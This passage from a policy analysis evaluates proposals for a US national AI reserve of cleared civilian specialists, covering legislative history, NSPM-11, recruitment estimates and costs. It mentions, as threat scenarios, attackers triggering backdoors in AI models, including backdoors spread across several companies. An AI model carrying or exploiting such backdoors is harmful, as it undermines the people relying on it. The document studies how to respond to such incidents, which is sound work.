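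AI reservists might refuse less often than FEMA's did. FEMA asked exhausted people to live in hard conditions far from home, often for the third time in a few months. An AI reservist might get one call in two years, and some could do unclassified tests from their own city. But FEMA's reservists had accepted a duty to be available, and a highly paid engineer has less reason to fear losing a part-time government appointment. Only unannounced drills would give a reliable refusal rate for AI specialists. An agency could call every reservist on a normal workday, ask who could start the next morning, and have a few of them come in.

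Drawing half the members from universities, national laboratories and nonprofits would probably leave more people free to respond. The reserve should also hold a few members back at the start of a response. FEMA had almost nobody left to send after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and an attacker might trigger one backdoor, wait until the specialists were busy, and then trigger another.

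## Designs for a national AI reserve

Proposals for a civilian reserve of technologists date back to at least 2020. Early designs would have given agencies regular part-time help with software and AI. Later ones are mostly for emergencies, so a member might hear nothing for a year and then have to start work the next morning. In June 2026, President Trump made an AI reserve official policy, but by early December OPM did not appear to have announced any members.

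### The 2021 digital corps

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, proposed a reserve in 2020 and again in its final report of March 2021. The report's chapter *Technical Talent in Government* called the talent shortage at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the greatest obstacle to making the country ready for AI by 2025.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would have kept their jobs and worked for the government at least 38 days a year. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, compared this to the National Guard, with two days a month and 14 days in the summer, Federal News Network reported in 2020. Corps members would have advised agencies, built software and taught staff, whether or not there was a crisis.

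In the 2020 version, the White House budget office would run the corps. Its full-time staff would lead groups of reservists, called nodes, and approve each project. Agencies would pay for the projects and for the reservists' time. Members would stay out of projects that conflicted with their regular work. They could receive up to $50,000 for AI-related education or student loans, which might attract recent graduates but would matter little to senior engineers at AI companies.

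The regular schedule would help in an emergency, because someone who had spent 38 days a year at the Energy Department would already have a computer account there and know whom to ask for the logs. But 38 days a year is a lot for a company to give up, and most of that time would go to ordinary projects.

The commission also wanted a Digital Service Academy, whose graduates would owe the government five years of full-time work, so it saw the reserve as an addition to permanent staff. It expected the academy's first 500 students to enrol three years after Congress provided the money. Its officials were still promoting both ideas after the final report came out, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, but Congress created neither.

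### Bills that did not become law

In 2021, Representatives Tony Gonzales, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a National Digital Reserve Corps. Their bill placed the corps in the General Services Administration and reduced the commitment to 30 days a year for three years. Like the commission's corps, it was meant for agencies' general digital needs.

The Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve, which Senators Jacky Rosen and Marsha Blackburn proposed the same year, was closer to surge capacity. Agencies could have called up civilian cyber specialists for posts of up to six months, without competitive hiring. The senators tried again in 2023 with separate bills for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. None of these stand-alone bills became law.

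Both proposals had sponsors from both parties, so a simple partisan split does not explain why they failed. Small bills often die because congressional leaders never find time for a vote, so supporters of an AI reserve have good reason to attach it to the yearly defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

### The IAPS corps and its four possible homes

O'Brien and colleagues designed their National AI Reserve Corps specifically for crises. It would draw on companies, universities, nonprofits, FFRDCs and independent researchers, and would choose members for particular skills. The government would start each member's clearance as soon as it decided to appoint them. Members would be SGEs with job protection like that of military reservists.

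A permanent office, perhaps led by a "National AI Incident Coordinator", would recruit and train the reserve's members and handle their ethics paperwork. In a crisis, it would work with the White House and other agencies to decide where to send each member. This would keep CISA and the Energy Department from competing for the same engineer.

The government would pay members only when it called them up, probably at General Schedule rates. Congress could allow higher rates or a capped stipend. O'Brien and colleagues want employers to make up the difference from members' usual pay as far as the law permits, including by continuing to award them company shares.

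Former officials have said that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failures, because members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. One proposed remedy is to hold joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, followed by debriefings with the agencies. Some of these could be held alongside major AI conferences to save travel, since many members would attend anyway. Any exercise involving secret intelligence would still need a secure room.

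O'Brien and colleagues compare four possible hosts for the corps without choosing one. The White House has prestige and has housed technology teams before, but it lacks the staff to run a large operation, and a new president can easily drop its programmes. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant legal powers and already runs the Surge Capacity Force. However, several researchers at leading AI companies said that they, and probably their colleagues, would be less likely to join a programme there because of the department's bureaucracy and some of its work.

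The Energy Department has a great deal of scientific talent, long experience working with universities and companies, and responsibility for protecting the power grid, but emergency response is not its main job. NIST has CAISI, whose staff understand the likely crises and the people who could help, but CAISI is small, already overloaded and inexperienced in crisis response.

The Department of Energy looks like the best single agency to house the reserve. Its laboratories could give reservists secure places to work, and its reputation is less likely to put researchers off. It would need help from CAISI to judge candidates and from Homeland Security to run a response, so the three should settle their roles before the first call-up.

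O'Brien and colleagues would prefer Congress to create the corps, mainly because that would allow more flexible pay, but OPM could start it sooner under Schedule A. The host agency would still need money for the office, though other agencies could reimburse it when they borrowed people.

### Two proposals from 2026

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposed a part-time "Tech Force Reserve". *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) suggested that members could serve as special government employees (SGEs) for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Congress could authorise $100 million to cover pay and clearances for a Pentagon version. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could begin a smaller pilot under existing law.

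Mahmood sets no target for the number of members. The reserve would mainly exist to help the Pentagon adopt AI, which makes it closer to the 2021 corps than to the IAPS design. It could still help in a crisis, since some members would already have clearances and know the Pentagon's systems.

ARI proposed a "Cleared AI Talent Reserve" in June 2026. Experts from companies and universities would get security clearances in advance, and the government could activate them at short notice. ARI wants Congress to write this into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 to give the reserve a legal basis and its own funding.

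The House drafts that ARI reviewed that month did not include the reserve. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by early December, so supporters could in principle still add it, but they had very little time.

| | NSCAI | O'Brien and colleagues | AFPI | ARI | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Digital experts with other jobs | AI security specialists from any sector | Technologists with private-sector jobs | AI experts from companies and universities | "Non-governmental AI talent" |
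| Vetting | Members avoid conflicting projects | Clearance on joining; ethics checks | Clearances, with money from Congress | Clearance before a crisis | Not specified |
| Pay | Agencies pay for time; up to $50,000 for education | General Schedule rates when called, or more if Congress agrees | Part of a $100 million fund | Not specified | Not specified |
| Home | White House budget office | White House, Energy, Homeland Security or NIST | Pentagon, at first | Not specified | OPM sets it up; permanent home not specified |
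| When members serve | 38 days a year | In a crisis or at an agency's request | Up to 130 days a year | In a crisis | "As needed" |
| Training | Regular work for agencies | About two exercises a year | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress, or Schedule A | SGE rules, with money from Congress | Defence policy act | Presidential memorandum |

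### What NSPM-11 orders

In the single sentence of NSPM-11's Section 5(b), the White House gave OPM's director 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed".

This instruction is weak because OPM could arguably have met its deadline by holding a meeting and assigning someone to write a plan. By contrast, in the next paragraph of the memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence the same 120 days to "develop and implement" an AI curriculum.

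OPM must coordinate with the secretary of homeland security. It must also consult the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of defence and energy, the White House budget director, relevant intelligence agencies, and the president's advisers on science, national security and homeland security. The Commerce Department is missing from this list, even though it runs CAISI. OPM can still ask CAISI for help, and it should, because OPM has little expertise in judging whether someone can find a backdoor in a model.

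O'Brien and colleagues did not include OPM among the four homes they considered for the reserve. OPM knows the hiring rules and has recruited for the Tech Force, but it does not run emergency operations. The order would let OPM create the reserve and then hand it to another agency. If OPM kept it, someone else would have to direct the members once they arrived.

The White House did not say how many people it wants, how much they would earn or whether all of them need clearances. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes the members as "top non-governmental experts", which suggests a fairly small group. It is also unclear whether national laboratory staff count as non-governmental, though they probably could, because contractors employ most of them.

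With an "as needed" trigger, OPM could let agencies call up members for small incidents without waiting for the president to declare an emergency. But the order doesn't say who decides when they are needed. In a fast-moving crisis, each agency might assume that another one should decide.

The order also provides no money, and the White House made the whole memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations". A classified annex was due by early September and might contain more detail, but potential recruits cannot read it.

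The idea for the reserve was six years old when Small Wars Journal called it "novel and untested", though it is untested for AI. OPM could have taken a detailed plan from the IAPS report.

### What has happened since June

OPM's 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. By early December, there appeared to be no public plan for the reserve and no announcement of its budget, leader or members. OPM may have started work privately, since the order does not require it to publish anything.

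OPM's silence about the reserve is notable because it publicises its other recruiting. FedScoop reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, discussed the Tech Force's 500 engineers at an event on 17 November and previewed more recruitment drives for particular departments. The report does not mention the reserve. In early December, OPM and the Pentagon jointly announced a long-range targeting team that will use Tech Force to find engineers, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*.

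Since October, Kupor has also helped lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is examining AI risks to energy, water and emergency services, among other things, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's report to Trump is due around the start of February 2027 and would be a natural place to set out a plan for the reserve.

Funding may be part of the reason for the delay, as Congress had still not settled overall spending levels for fiscal year 2027 in early December. Temporary funding laws usually stop agencies from starting new programmes, unless Congress makes an exception. The exceptions that Defense Daily highlighted from the White House's latest list were for munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence system.

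Any delay in selecting members adds to an already long wait for clearances. If OPM had selected the first members on the day of the deadline, and each had needed a first Top Secret clearance at the average speed for contractors, they would have been ready around 3 June 2027, almost a year after Trump signed the memorandum.

OPM could set up a small reserve much sooner by starting with people who already have clearances, such as staff at FFRDCs, the national laboratories and defence companies. Even 20 such people would be far better than none, and they could test the call-up procedure while other recruits waited for clearances.

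### From 2,000 specialists to 50 responders

Nobody knows how many people outside government could do this work, so any estimate of a reserve's size relies on assumptions. The example below assumes 2,000 qualified people, of whom 160 are able and willing to join the reserve. In a particular crisis, 50 of those members are available and start work.

The last two columns change one assumption at a time. For example, if 40% of eligible specialists were willing to join instead of 20%, about 101 would respond.

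| Step | Assumption | People left | Plausible range | Responders across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people outside government | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 25 to 101 |
| US citizens | 50% | 1,000 | 40% to 65% | 40 to 66 |
| Willing to join | 20% | 200 | 5% to 40% | 13 to 101 |
| Pass vetting and stay in the reserve | 80% | 160 | 60% to 90% | 38 to 57 |
| Have no conflict of interest in this crisis | 75% | 120 | 50% to 90% | 34 to 60 |
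| Employer can spare them | 70% | 84 | 40% to 85% | 29 to 61 |
| Accept and start within two days | 60% | 50 | 40% to 80% | 34 to 67 |

A little evidence supports some of these figures. Non-citizens earned most American AI doctorates in 2022, but many specialists have no doctorate. The 60% acceptance rate is slightly higher than FEMA's rate for Hurricane Irma. The starting figure of 2,000 is a guess, based on the hundreds of safety and security researchers at the leading companies and smaller numbers elsewhere.

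Willingness to join matters most because it is so uncertain. Many technologists like the idea of public service. Mahmood reports that the Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. About 11,000 technologists have expressed interest through the Tech Talent Project, a group that helps governments recruit, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. But filling in a form is much easier than joining a reserve, which would mean accepting a long background check, giving up cannabis and promising to be available at short notice for years.

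The government also has more influence over people's willingness to join than over the number of qualified citizens. If putting the reserve in Homeland Security reduced the willing share from 20% to 15%, a call-up would yield 38 people instead of 50. OPM could cheaply get a better estimate of the willing share by describing two or three designs to a few hundred specialists and asking which they would join.

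OPM should set a target for each skill and use those targets to calculate how many people to recruit. Fifty people with the right skills would be a substantial team for one suspected backdoor, but that total would be misleading if 40 of them were good at testing chatbots and only two had ever removed a backdoor.

### What 50 responders would cost

The next estimate assumes that the government calls up the reserve once a year for 20 working days. It uses the 2025 maximum of $625 a day for experts and the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, including overhead. The other prices are invented.

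| Yearly item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Programme office with ten permanent staff | $3.5 million |
| Computing power and running two exercises | $2.0 million |
| $10,000 retainer for each of 160 members | $1.6 million |
| Eight paid training days for each member | $0.8 million |
| Travel to the exercises, at $1,500 a trip | $0.5 million |
| Clearances for 32 replacement members | $0.2 million |
| Pay and travel for one call-up of 50 people | $0.9 million |
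| Total | $9.5 million |

Employing 50 specialists permanently at the same $350,000 rate would cost $17.5 million a year, so the reserve would provide 50 responders for a little over half the price. The reserve's first year would cost somewhat more than later ones, because clearing all 160 members would cost at least $800,000. Employing all 160 permanently would cost $56 million a year.

The permanent team of 50 employees, however, would provide about 11,000 working days a year, while the reserve would provide 1,000 days of emergency work plus some training. Each emergency day would cost about $9,500, compared with roughly $1,600 for an employee's day. A reserve is good value if the government needs 50 extra specialists rarely rather than every week.

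Willingness to join also has the largest effect on how the reserve's cost compares with that of permanent employees. If only 5% of eligible specialists were willing, the reserve would provide 13 responders but still need its office and computers. It would cost about $6.5 million, or $500,000 per responder, which is more than permanent employees would cost. The two options would cost the same if about 8% were willing. At 40%, the reserve would cost about $13.5 million and provide 101 responders, while employing that many people permanently would cost $35 million.

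By contrast, higher pay during a call-up would add little to the total. Paying each responder what the engineer in the earlier examples costs her company, about $48,000 for 20 days, would add $1.8 million. If Congress allowed such pay and it persuaded many more people to join, it would probably be worth the money, although officials would have to explain why reservists earned several times as much as the employees working beside them.

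### Whether permanent staff should come first

AFPI's proposals show that this debate is less polarised than it sounds. Mahmood supports a part-time reserve and also wants Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year to act as a "technical strike team" that lends its expertise to other agencies. Mahmood would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts, with much more freedom over pay and procedure.

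Permanent staff can prevent emergencies as well as respond to them, and no company can call them back. The lower end of Mahmood's range would pay for about 140 people at $350,000 each, if CAISI spent nothing on computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues' objection that hundreds of permanent specialists would cost too much seems too strong. Three hundred employees at $350,000 each would cost $105 million a year, about the same as AFPI's Pentagon pilot and a tiny share of the defence budget. Legal pay limits are a more convincing obstacle. Mahmood reports that the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000, so many of the best candidates would turn down a government job even if Congress fully funded it.

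They also doubt that the government will hire many specialists while it is cutting its workforce. Recent losses support this doubt. Time's Bennett reported in 2025 that Trump's cuts had undermined Biden's AI recruitment drive, and MeriTalk reported that one IRS research group said it lost 63 employees who had worked on AI that year.

A government that cuts permanent specialists could cut a reserve even more easily, because reservists have other jobs and would not lose their livelihoods. The damage might also stay hidden until the next crisis.

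The example reserve would cost almost as much as the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for fiscal year 2026. Taking the money from CAISI would be a mistake because it would weaken the team best placed to choose and direct the reservists. If Congress provided only an extra $10 million, the money should probably pay for about 28 permanent specialists first. OPM could still spend a few hundred thousand dollars on clearing the first outside experts.

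With more money, permanent staff could handle prevention and small incidents, and the reserve could supply rare skills and extra people for large ones. No plausible permanent team would keep several of the best people in each of eight specialities waiting for an emergency.

### Skills that go stale

A reservist recruited in 2027 may no longer be useful in 2030. AI methods change quickly, and a good engineer may have become a manager who no longer tests models herself.

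O'Brien and colleagues point out, though, that most reservists would keep up with new systems in their regular jobs. A permanent employee who cannot use the newest models may fall behind faster.

A reservist's knowledge of government will fade, however. After a year away, she may have forgotten how to request classified files, and the official she met at the last exercise may have left. Two exercises a year would help. The reserve should also replace members who no longer pass its technical tests, and the cost estimate allows for replacing one in five each year.

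### When everyone is needed at once

A reserve looks weakest when a crisis affects the whole industry. If someone found a way to plant backdoors in models from several leading companies, half the reservists might have a conflict of interest, and employers might release only 30% of the rest. At the same acceptance rate as before, the reserve of 160 would yield about 14 people, while the government would need more than 50.

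Its supporters can reply that 14 experts with clearances would still be valuable, and that the government would be worse off trying to recruit strangers that week. Recruiting more members from outside the AI companies would help too.

That would not fully solve the problem, because moving a company's engineers into government could slow repairs to its own models. In an industry-wide crisis, it may be better to leave most of them where they are and use the reserve to check their work and pass warnings between companies. The government would also need a permanent team, since it could not be sure of having anyone else.

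### Outsiders who need insiders

Reservists would need permanent staff to direct them. If 50 specialists arrived on the same morning without direction, they could easily spend the first two days repeating each other's tests or changing evidence that investigators needed.

If each permanent employee could direct five reservists, a call-up of 50 would need ten employees with enough technical knowledge to assign the work and question the results. The programme office in the cost estimate has ten staff, but some would be busy with clearances, travel and requests from other agencies. The host agency would have to supply several more supervisors, which few agencies could do for AI security today. A large reserve could therefore be less useful than a smaller one that its hosts can manage.

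The NSCAI corps would have handled this better than the newer designs because its members would have worked with agencies throughout the year. A crisis reserve could copy part of that approach by assigning each member to a likely host agency, where they would spend two or three of their training days. Members could still go elsewhere in an emergency.

### Whether a reserve would outlast the president

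A new president could cancel the reserve on the first day in office. Trump used NSPM-11 itself to rescind President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. ARI argues that this vulnerability makes the reserve the least durable of the recent efforts to find AI talent, even though it is the only one devoted to AI.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the memorandum's major elements into defence and intelligence legislation, with money for talent. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the Biden and Trump memorandums. His reading suggests that a useful reserve might survive a change of president, perhaps under another name.

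A law would make the reserve harder to cancel but, as with the Cold War executive reserve, would not guarantee that agencies maintained it. A good law would therefore name a host agency, authorise yearly funding and require public reports on how many members had clearances and how many answered the last drill. Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

OPM may never get the money or staff to build the reserve, which is a more urgent danger than cancellation by Trump's successor, who won't take office until January 2029. But an engineer deciding in 2027 whether to spend eight months getting a clearance would reasonably want to know that the reserve will exist after 2029, and nobody can currently promise that.
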